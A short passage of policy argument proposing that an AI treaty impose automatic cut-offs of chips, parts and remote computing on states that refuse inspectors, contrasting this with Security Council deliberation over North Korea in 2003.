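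Automatic penalties would spare governments a long debate. In 2003 the Security Council had to decide what to do about North Korea, and any of its five permanent members could have blocked a response. An AI treaty could instead require members to stop supplying chips, spare parts and remote computing as soon as a state refused inspectors. The penalty should depend on that refusal and not on the notice of withdrawal, because a state that would be punished for announcing its departure has more reason to prepare in secret.
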